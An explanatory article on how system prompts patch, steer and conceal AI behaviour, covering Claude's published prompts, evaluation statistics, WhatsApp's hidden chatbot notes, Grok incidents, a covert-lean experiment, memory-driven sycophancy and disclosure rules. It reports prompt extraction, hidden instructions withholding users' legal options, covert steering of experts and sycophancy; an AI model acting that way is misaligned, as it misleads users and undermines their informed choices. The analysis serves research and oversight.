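In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls such an instruction a "hot fix", a software engineering term for an urgent repair to a product in use.

When Anthropic assessed the safety of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors and had weaknesses in child safety. It reported that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed both problems. The prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 probably includes some of the new text. For example, it forbids suggesting that people draw red lines on their skin as a substitute for self-harm, a rule absent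 from the Opus 4.8 prompt of twelve days earlier.

This fix affects only people who use Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A company that built a counselling service on Fable 5 had to write similar instructions itself or accept the weaker behaviour.

### Testing the pattern on Claude's published prompts

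If prompt fixes follow these four stages, instructions should disappear from the prompt when a new model no longer needs them. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the prompts of 5 February and 16 April. Three things that Anthropic had included for Opus 4.6 were gone:

- an instruction to avoid emotes and actions inside asterisks, such as \*smiles\*, unless the user asks for them
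- an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward"
- a note that Donald Trump is the current president

The prompts don't show why these lines disappeared. Willison infers that the first two were removed because the new model no longer had the bad habits. He writes that Opus 4.6 would have denied that Trump was president without the third line, and that Opus 4.7 doesn't need it because its newer training data gives it reliable knowledge up to January 2026. But Opus 4.6 already had reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration. Its training data may have contained too little about those months to outweigh years of text about the 2020 election.

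The word ban came back six weeks later, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and its later history is uneven:

| Model | Date of prompt (2026) | Words to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | no ban |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | "genuinely", "honestly", "actually" |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | no ban |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | the original three, with a reason |
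| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | the original three, with a reason |

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) bans words that insist on Claude's honesty, because Claude is honest by default and such words come across as disingenuous. The ban was still in the 9 November revision, which already lists Fable 5.2 among the current models.

If training removed the habit in Opus 4.7, the removal was not permanent, because each new model goes through its own training, which can bring an old habit back. A later revision in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives some support to Willison's inference about Opus 4.7. By 9 November Anthropic had added rules about children's medicine to the prompts of both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, but it had not restored the word ban for Opus 4.7. The line about asterisks fits the four stages best, because it has not returned in the prompts for Opus 4.8,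 Fable 5 or Opus 5.

Developers may also delete prompt text for reasons unrelated to training. In April, the prompt for Opus 4.7 had a new section telling Claude to attempt a task before asking about minor details. By November the section was gone, although the model was the same. Anthropic may have found it unnecessary or changed its mind. It may also have moved the text elsewhere, since it publishes only one version of the core prompt, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped its rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude. Breunig can only guess whether those rules had made conversations end abruptly or reduced use of the product.

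Sending the same questions to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through the API, without a system prompt, and counting how often each model writes "honestly" would directly measure the habit each learned in training. The wording of a system prompt is only indirect evidence of that habit.

Prompt fixes can also cause new faults. Breunig says Fable 5 and Opus 5 write terribly, compressing lists of short points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a rule that discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. This explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5, whose published prompt allowed bullet points from the start when they improved clarity. By 30 October, Anthropic had added a paragraph to the Opus 5 prompt, asking for plain writing and forbidding stock phrases such as "worth noting".

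### What a full system prompt can suppress

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well Claude's system prompts hold back unwanted trained behaviours. Companies assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, each made for one purpose, and a model can learn accidental patterns from them. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." They think some feature of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user.

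To find such faults, the researchers built a program that searches in rounds. A language model writes questions with various features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes or no, and another model scores how badly each reply goes wrong. The program then favours the features that appeared in the worst cases. The researchers took 45 questions from each search, reworded each in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to every version. In most of these tests, tens of per cent of the replies still showed the fault, so it was not just the result of one particular wording or a chance reply.

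They then repeated the search and the rewording test on Claude models with Anthropic's full published prompts in the context. The prompts greatly reduced the failure rates but did not eliminate the faults.

Murray and colleagues suggest two explanations. The prompts' detailed descriptions of the intended behaviour may counteract the faults directly, or the extra text may simply make the context less like the training examples that caused them. They found evidence for the second explanation in Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to deny true statements about inventions, such as "Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod". Almost any earlier exchange in the context made these denials less frequent, even when the exchange itself contained one. Running Claude with irrelevant text of the same length as its system prompt would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not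 report such a test.

Training can address the cause. When the researchers trained models with fewer examples that denied invented claims, or added examples that confirmed true ones, the models denied true claims less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is the third stage of a prompt fix, and it requires someone to find the data responsible, which is much harder than writing an instruction.

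### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt fix that went wrong in April 2026 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which helped it on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic responded with training, product changes and new prompt instructions. One was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and another limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

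Anthropic tested the change for several weeks and found no loss in its evaluations. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, and while investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

The length limits account for only part of the complaints. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. One possible reason is that the text an agent writes between steps stays in its context, where later steps can use it.

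Simple statistics help to explain how weeks of testing could miss the problem. Suppose an agent solves a share p of its tasks, and a developer runs n tasks with each of two prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two prompts each succeed on about 80% of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is 4 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. The developer would need about 1,400 tasks per prompt for 3 points to equal two standard errors. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces the noise somewhat. More runs do not help if the tasks never require the ability that the instruction harms, which is why Anthropic also needed a broader set of tasks.

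Anthropic found the cause by ablation, which means removing lines from the prompt to see what each one does:

effect of line i = score with the full prompt − score without line i

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also continues to run ablations, which remove lines from the prompt to measure whether each one helps or does harm. It has built tools for reviewing prompt changes and plans to release changes gradually if they could make the model less capable. Length limits added in response to the wordiness of Opus 4.7 also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now restricts instructions meant for one model to that model.

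Removing one line at a time can miss effects that depend on several lines. If two lines repeat the same harmful instruction, removing only one changes nothing. Testing a 100-line prompt takes 100 ablations to remove each line and 4,950 to remove each pair. If the developer counts any difference of two standard errors as real, about five of 100 lines that have no effect will look important by chance.

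### Removing 80% of a prompt

Three months later, Anthropic made a much larger change in the opposite direction. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team reports that the company removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Conflicting instructions were part of the reason. When the team read records of its own sessions, it found single requests whose context included both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These instructions came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are files of guidance for particular tasks. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first.

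Another problem was rules with exceptions. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explains that some instructions were right in about 90% of cases, but the model received them every time. One told Claude to verify every change to a user interface, even when the user only wanted to correct a few words quickly.

Suppose a rule gives the right result in 90% of cases and models always obey it. The rule improves the results of a model that would get 80% of cases right by its own judgement, but worsens those of a model that would get 97% right. A rule can therefore help one generation of models and hold back the next. Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, and the older models keep the full version.

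The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic also removed many examples because newer models often followed them too closely. Users have had similar experiences with their own instructions. Breunig describes a reviewer whose existing skill for making slides gave terrible results with Fable 5 until he deleted a good part of it.

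The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because some of it moved. Instructions for code review and verification are now in skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and instructions for using a tool are in the tool's description. Prompts also don't always get shorter. Breunig found that Fable 5.1's rule about which financial details count as sensitive had grown much longer, while a set of numerical rules for web searches had shrunk to a single sentence.

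*No measurable loss* also depends on what Anthropic measured. A coding evaluation typically gives the agent a task and checks whether the finished program passes its tests. It would probably not detect:

- comments or planning documents that the user did not want
- replies that are too long, too short or irritating
- an agent that stops after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue
- worse behaviour in conversations about anything other than code
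- rare but serious mistakes, such as deleting a user's files

Wu told Willison that users had complained about Claude Code suggesting it was time to sleep and asking whether to continue. Her team is writing evaluations for such behaviours, but the evaluations do not yet cover everything.

Rare mistakes are hard to rule out even with a suitable test. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 1,000 test tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or 3,000 serious mistakes in a million tasks. A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases may be worth keeping if it prevents such mistakes. An earlier revision of Claude Code's prompt, in September 2025, seems to have followed this reasoning. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, it softened many rules but tightened those for git, a program that stores the history of code, by forbidding destructive commands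 unless the user explicitly asked for them.

The results of Murray and colleagues suggest that a much shorter system prompt could also bring back odd habits that no line in the old prompt mentioned, if part of the old prompt's benefit came from the mere presence of extra text. The effect may be small in Claude Code, where the context usually contains plenty of other text, but it could be larger for a simple chatbot with a two-line prompt.

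### What a long prompt costs

A prompt of 3,000 tokens adds 3 billion input tokens over one million requests. Prices vary between models, but at $5 per million input tokens, the prompt would cost $15,000.

Caching greatly reduces the cost of a prompt, since the provider can reuse the prompt's stored vectors as long as the beginning of the context is identical. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, a prompt that would otherwise cost $15,000 costs $1,500. Providers delete cached prompts after a period without requests, so a product with infrequent requests saves less. If one request in ten is charged at the full price, the total is $2,850.

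The saving depends partly on the prompt's layout and length. Willison points out that Anthropic puts the current date a few lines from the end of its prompt, so that everything before it stays the same from day to day. Very short prompts may not qualify for the saving, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for Opus 5.

The training run can be a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. Suppose the kitchenware shop trains three times on 1,000 examples of 400 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens. That is 1.2 million tokens, or $30. If writing and checking the examples and testing the result costs another $5,000, the shop breaks even after about 335,000 requests without caching, or about 3.4 million with it. Each policy change would mean paying again for at least part of the preparation and testing.

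A higher price for using the tuned model could cancel the saving from removing the system prompt. If each request also contains 300 tokens of conversation and produces a 200-token reply, at $25 per million output tokens, a million requests cost $6,500 without the system prompt. A provider that charges 23% more for a fine-tuned model would add about $1,500, as much as the cached prompt costs. For most developers, cost is therefore a weak reason to train a behaviour into the weights. Developers with a very long prompt or a very busy product have a stronger reason, and could distil the prompt once its wording has settled.

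### Deciding where a behaviour belongs

Cost matters less than five properties of the behaviour itself.

A prompt suits rules that change often or differ between products. A rule for one shop, for example, should not go into the weights of a model that many companies share.

Neither method is perfectly reliable, so a developer should combine training, instructions and software checks if a single failure could do serious harm. A prompt is the better choice when a change is urgent. For instance, Anthropic added a long section to the prompt for Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing song lyrics. It did so within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

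Finally, the choice depends on who needs to inspect the rule. Managers, lawyers and auditors can read a prompt but not a model's weights, and a company can record who changed the prompt and when. At Anthropic, a designated employee must approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Applied to four behaviours, these criteria give different answers:

| | Today's date | Refund policy | Tone of voice | Refusing to help with weapons |
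|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it changes | Daily | When the shop decides | Rarely | Rarely |
| Differences between products | Few | Large | Moderate | Very few |
| Cost of a lapse | Usually small | A disputed refund | Small | Possibly many deaths |
| Urgency | Every day | Often the same day | Low | High when someone finds a gap |
| Who needs to inspect it | The developer | Staff and managers | The people responsible for the brand | The model maker and outside evaluators |
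| Best place | Prompt | Prompt and software | Prompt first, then perhaps training | Training, prompt and software |

The choice is easiest for the current date. Training cannot supply it because it changes after training ends, but software can insert it into the prompt.

The refund policy also belongs in the prompt, where the shop can change it in a minute and the model can apply its conditions to a particular order. The shop should not rely on the prompt alone to protect its money. If the assistant can start a payment, the payment software should always require staff approval. This would stop a mistaken promise from moving any money, though the promise could still annoy a customer and lead to a dispute.

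Training has a clearer advantage for tone. A tone is easier to demonstrate than to describe, it should be the same in nearly every reply, and Marquardt and Brule's models learned one from a few thousand examples. The shop should still begin with a prompt that includes a sample reply, because that may be good enough and is easy to revise. Training makes more sense once the shop has settled on a tone and the prompt still fails to produce it consistently. If the shop sells under two brands that share a model, it should keep the differences between the brands in the prompt.

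The refusal to help with weapons must be trained into the model, since developers write their own system prompts and may leave the subject out. But training can leave gaps, and a prompt can narrow them. When Anthropic evaluated Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The published prompt includes an instruction to consider the conversation as a whole, so that a user cannot obtain a weapon design in small steps.

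Software outside the model can add protection that does not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 redirect queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 5, and this redirection affects fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the model wrongly helped with one dangerous request in 1,000 and the software missed one in 100, both would fail on one dangerous request in 100,000, provided their failures were independent. The failures would not be independent against a determined attacker, who would look for wording that gets past both.

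## Instructions and information the user cannot see

A customer of the kitchenware shop sees the assistant's replies but not the system prompt. If the assistant never mentions some option, the customer can't tell whether the shop told it not to, whether training made it tend to leave the option out, or whether the option doesn't exist.

### Hidden text and secret text

Hidden context is secret only if the user has no way to find out what it contains, and much of it is not secret:

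| Text in the context | Visible in the chat | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's core prompt for claude.ai | No | Yes, Anthropic publishes it |
| Claude's memories of a user | No | Yes, in the user's settings |
| Descriptions of Claude's tools | No | Not from Anthropic, but Claude can repeat them |
| A typical shop's system prompt | No | Only if it leaks |

The third row comes from Willison, who found in April 2026 that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. Claude listed 23 tools for him.

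A developer cannot make a prompt reliably secret, because the model has to read it to follow it. An order not to reveal the prompt is one more instruction, which the model may fail to follow. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, a student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its instructions, which gave it the internal name Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine. In their review, Neumann and colleagues found that researchers still report consistently high success in extracting system prompts, with many methods and from many models.

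OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, included leaked system prompts in its 2025 list for language model applications. It advises developers to keep passwords out of the prompt and not to rely on the prompt for security. The shop could publish its refund rule without harm, but if its prompt allowed the assistant to offer 15% off to customers who threaten to leave, anyone who learned of this could get the discount by making the same threat. The shop should let its software decide who qualifies, and tell the model about the offer only when a customer does.

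### WhatsApp's notes about regulators

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting personal data, noticed text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. The company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them, according to *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* by Redact's founder, Saltman (2026). Most were mundane, as Rijo (2026) points out in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*. Some explained that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

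Two blocks differed from the others by restricting what WhatsApp's AI could say about regulators and privacy law. One was on the page about deleting an account, which users can do only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For people who had lost their phone or number, WhatsApp gave its AI the waiting periods for automatic deletion and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other block applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. In it, WhatsApp told the AI to refer legal matters to a qualified professional and not to mention privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up.

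There is good evidence that the text existed. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) notes that the sentence about regulators appears in an archived copy of the deletion page from 9 October but not in one from 18 October. WhatsApp also confirmed to WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot. It blamed their appearance on public pages on a bug, since fixed, which does not explain why WhatsApp wrote them.

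The effect on users is much less certain. The notes show what WhatsApp wanted its chatbot to do, but not how often the chatbot complied or whether the instructions kept anyone from complaining to a regulator. The text has been removed from the public pages, but the chatbot may still receive it. Saltman writes that the only answer a locked-out person got was to wait up to a year. That is an inference from the instructions, and the year applies only in the United States. Elsewhere WhatsApp generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days.

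WhatsApp told WIRED that it did not want its chatbots to offer legal advice. This is a reasonable explanation for the second note, since a chatbot that interprets privacy law for an angry customer could make expensive mistakes. It explains the first note less well, because telling people that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe mentions one.

A user could not tell from the chatbot's reply that it had left something out. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the developer's prompt contains. This rule would not make the chatbot name the regulator, but the user would know to look elsewhere.

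### Two incidents with Grok

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, has twice blamed hidden instructions for Grok's behaviour on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI explained that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its internal rules. It promised to review prompt changes more strictly and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

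In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI attributed them to an update to the software around the model that added outdated instructions to the context for about 16 hours. According to xAI, Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A model that copies the tone of a hateful post may well produce more hate, even if no instruction calls for antisemitism.

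Grok's posts were public, so its behaviour is not in dispute, but the explanation of the causes comes from xAI. The company said it had found the harmful instructions in July by experimentally removing parts of the prompt. This is the right kind of test, but outsiders could not repeat it on the same system. xAI did not publicly identify who had changed the prompt in May. Both episodes started and ended suddenly, which fits a change of prompt better than a change of weights.

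If xAI's account is right, the July incident also shows a limit of publishing prompts. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for almost two months, but the outdated instructions came from software that added them separately.

### Experts who followed a hidden lean

These cases show what companies instructed their models to do, or what the models then wrote, but not how users' decisions changed. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this. It starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves.

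In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has. The specialists had data from a fictional farming cooperative and about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how much an advisory programme benefited farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

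On the way they faced four choices without a single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
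| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The researchers used a hidden system prompt to instruct the agent to favour that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the prompt also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

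On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip unrelated to their choices would have matched them 50% of the time. If f is the share of decisions that follow the lean, and it is the same for both options, then

P(option A | agent favours A) − P(option A | agent favours B) = f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

With f = 0.86, this comes to 72 percentage points, the same as the paper's main estimate. In a simple model, the lean determined 72% of the decisions. The other 28% did not depend on it, but half of those matched it by chance, so 72 + 14 = 86% matched it overall.

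The researchers had registered four effects to measure. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| A recommendation that conflicts with the participant's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
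| Switching sides after taking one | +53 points | below 0.001 |

There is only weak evidence that the agent's lean on the final recommendation directly affected that recommendation. But the four analytical choices determine the estimate behind it, so a hidden instruction that affects those choices can influence the recommendation without mentioning it. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

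No participant suspected that the agent had an assigned lean. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Although 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

The agent influenced participants without lying, so a rule against deceptive prompts would not have prevented this. It made an honest case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 77% of decisions, it stated its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

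Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the study does not show that the analyses got worse. The study used synthetic data and only one task. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. A specialist with strong opinions about farm productivity might have resisted more. The researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had already started. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters little to them and the lean agrees with their own biases. The first condition fits this low-stakes task, but the study did not vary the stakes.

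An agent can also have a lean without being instructed to. When the researchers ran it with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the five choices were independent, each would have to be the same about 98% of the time (0.981⁵ ≈ 0.91). The agent might press its view less when it isn't told to argue for one side. But a default lean pushes everyone who uses the model in the same direction, unlike leans assigned by coin flip, which vary between analysts.

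Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. KIberblick advises users to write down their own inclination first. Both ideas address the timing that made the agent so influential, but the trial did not test them.

### Memories the user has forgotten about

Hidden context can distort replies without anyone intending it. Many chatbots save facts about their users and add them to the system prompt of later conversations. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets suitable recipes without mentioning it again. But an old political remark could also affect an answer about economics, which the user might not expect.

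Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models for three kinds of failure. Each of their 500 cases combines a question with 4 to 16 stored memories:

- **Leakage** (200 cases): a memory from one area of life inappropriately affects an answer about another, for example when school experiences colour medical advice.
- **Sycophancy** (200 cases): the question calls for an objective answer, but the model defers to the user's stored beliefs or identity.
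- **Missed memories** (100 cases): a memory is relevant, but the model ignores it or uses only part of what it needs.

Another language model graded the replies. For leakage and sycophancy it gave scores from 1 to 5, with 3 or more as a failure.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Missed memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
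| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These numbers look worse than everyday use would, for two reasons. Pulipaka and colleagues generated three replies for each leakage and sycophancy case and counted the case as failed if any of them failed. If single replies fail with probability p in every case, independently, then

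1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.53

gives p ≈ 22%. If instead some cases always fail and the others never do, the rate for single replies is also 53%. The true figure for a model at the median should lie between the two. For sycophancy the same reasoning gives a range from 72% to 98%.

The other reason is that the researchers searched for difficult cases. A program varied the memories and questions, kept the combinations that triggered failures most reliably, and confirmed them on other models. People then checked that the cases were realistic. The rates therefore measure how often models fail in hard cases rather than in ordinary conversations.

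The memories caused much of the leakage and sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped them at random between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous rate. Turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used more natural material, two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. In three of the five models, condensed memory profiles increased agreement with the user more than any other kind of context did. One model showed no significant change, so memory does not necessarily make a model sycophantic.

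Rewriting the general system prompt may not solve the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the failures were consistent across different system prompts and when they rephrased the questions. They conclude that the failures reflect how models use memories rather than any particular wording. This is probably because a general prompt describes the assistant's role and style but not which memories matter for a question, so the model still attends to the memories in its context however the prompt is worded.

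Telling five models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced the failures but also removed much of the useful personalisation. A program that repeatedly revised the prompt based on examples of failures produced a better compromise. The final prompt contained instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

Keeping memories out of the context involves a similar trade-off. One filter passed on only memories whose vectors were close enough to the question's. At its strictest setting, it reduced leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed 97% of cases where a memory would have helped. Using a language model as the filter cut leakage to 31%, raised missed memories from 19% to 27%, and left sycophancy nearly unchanged. A stored belief about the topic of a question looks relevant, which may be why the filter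 lets it through.

Stored memories are easier to inspect than most hidden context, but a user who reads "works as a nurse" in a list of memories can't easily guess how it will affect the answer to a question about savings.

### Arguments about publishing system prompts

The case for publication has three premises:

1. Hidden instructions can influence users in ways that they cannot detect from the replies.
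2. People who can read the instructions can correct for them or object.
3. Publishing them costs developers little.

The covert-lean study supports the first premise well, but the second is less certain for individual users. Participants didn't learn of the lean while they worked, so the results don't show whether a warning would have helped. Few customers would read a prompt of several thousand words before asking about a pan, but journalists, researchers and competitors would. Willison's comparisons of Claude's prompts show how much an outsider can learn from them, and WhatsApp took its notes off the help pages within ten days of Redact's discovery.

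Developers who keep their prompts confidential dispute the third premise. Neumann and colleagues found three common reasons for secrecy: protecting proprietary information, making attacks on the prompt harder, and preserving safety rules. As an argument, this also has three premises:

1. Some prompts contain valuable work or details that an attacker could exploit.
2. Confidentiality keeps this material from competitors and attackers.
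3. The harm prevented is greater than the users' loss.

The first premise is true of some prompts. A company may spend months testing the prompt for a coding agent, and a published list of warning signs for fraud would help fraudsters avoid them. The second is weak because researchers often succeed in extracting prompts, though secrecy can still slow a casual attacker or leave a competitor unsure whether a leaked copy is complete. The third depends on the passage. A shop has a fair reason to hide its fraud checks, but its customers lose something important if it hides an instruction not to mention their legal rights.

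A developer can therefore publish only part of a system prompt. The shop could publish every rule that limits what customers can learn or do, keep its fraud checks private, and show the complete prompt to an auditor.

Anthropic shows that a large company can publish much of its prompt. Its archive goes back to July 2024, and readers can follow how the prompts change from model to model. The archive omits the tool descriptions, which also contain instructions. Willison considers them arguably more important than the published prompts for people who want to make full use of Claude. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, but xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025.

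### What the rules require

None of the rules that Neumann and colleagues discuss require companies to publish their system prompts for ordinary users. They found only eight government documents that explicitly address system prompts, and the two most detailed come from the United States and the European Union.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second standard, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor may show compliance by disclosing its system prompt or by providing other evidence, such as specifications or evaluations.

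The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, explained in December 2025 how to apply the order. Its minimum requirement is general documentation, such as a model card, which usually does not include the system prompt. Depending on the planned use, an agency may also ask about four subjects:

- how the vendor trained the model
- how it evaluated the model
- which controls it added for organisations
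- what other companies in the supply chain changed

The guidance mentions system prompts under all of these except evaluation. Neumann and colleagues object that this assumes inspecting the wording is enough. An agency could receive a prompt that tells the model to be neutral without receiving any evidence that it is.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies comply with the AI Act. For advanced models that could pose systemic risks, companies following the code are expected to give evaluation teams a specification containing the model's intended principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The teams can then compare the model's behaviour with the stated intentions. The code does not require a history of prompt changes or new tests when the prompt changes. Companies revise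 their prompts often, so an evaluation could soon describe a prompt that is no longer in use.

Britain's ethics framework for public-sector AI, updated in December 2025, also asks project teams to document their system prompts.

Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a standard but the model behaves differently. The evidence on reliability supports this concern, since models break some of their rules when a prompt contains many, and several follow the user's instruction over the system's when the two conflict. A product may also combine prompts from the model maker, a software vendor and the company that uses it, none of whom sees the full text. Neumann and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for behavioural tests and a record of each change as well as the text. They would standardise particular wording only if tests showed that it worked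 across different products.

### Reading a prompt and testing for a trained lean

Anyone can read the shop's refund prompt in a minute and see what the shop wants. Checking whether the assistant obeys it takes longer, but the prompt shows what to test, and a tester can ask the same questions with and without a suspicious line.

A trained lean has no text to read. Lasser calls this kind of steering much more opaque than a transparent system prompt. A tester has to think of a question that brings the lean out and ask it many times. Suppose that a neutral model would choose each of two options half the time, while this one chooses A with probability p. With n runs the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n, so a difference of two standard errors takes

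n ≈ 1 / (p − ½)²

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 100 runs, while a 90% preference takes only a handful. The harder part is finding the right question to test, because a model can have preferences on millions of questions. A preference also doesn't prove bias, because the preferred option may be better. If a tester suspects a line in the system prompt, they can compare the model's answers with and without it. If the preference came from training, the best comparison is often an earlier version of the model, which only its maker may have.

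Automated testing makes the search easier. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. However, a slight preference between two reasonable statistical methods would probably attract less attention than the behaviours the agent was looking for.

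### Would disclosure rules push developers towards training?

If a law required companies to publish their system prompts but nothing about their training, a company with an embarrassing instruction could use context distillation to train the instruction's effect into the weights, then publish a harmless prompt. The existing rules are too recent and too flexible to show whether companies would do this, so any prediction has to be based on their incentives.

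Most developers would have little reason to hide an instruction by training it into the model. A shop, for example, has no need to hide its refund rule, and training would make the rule harder to change. Small companies often can't train the models they use, and access to training became more limited in 2026. Model makers can train their own models, but a bias in the weights may spread to every product built on the model, including products made by customers who would object. The training data would also leave a record that a court or a former employee could reveal.

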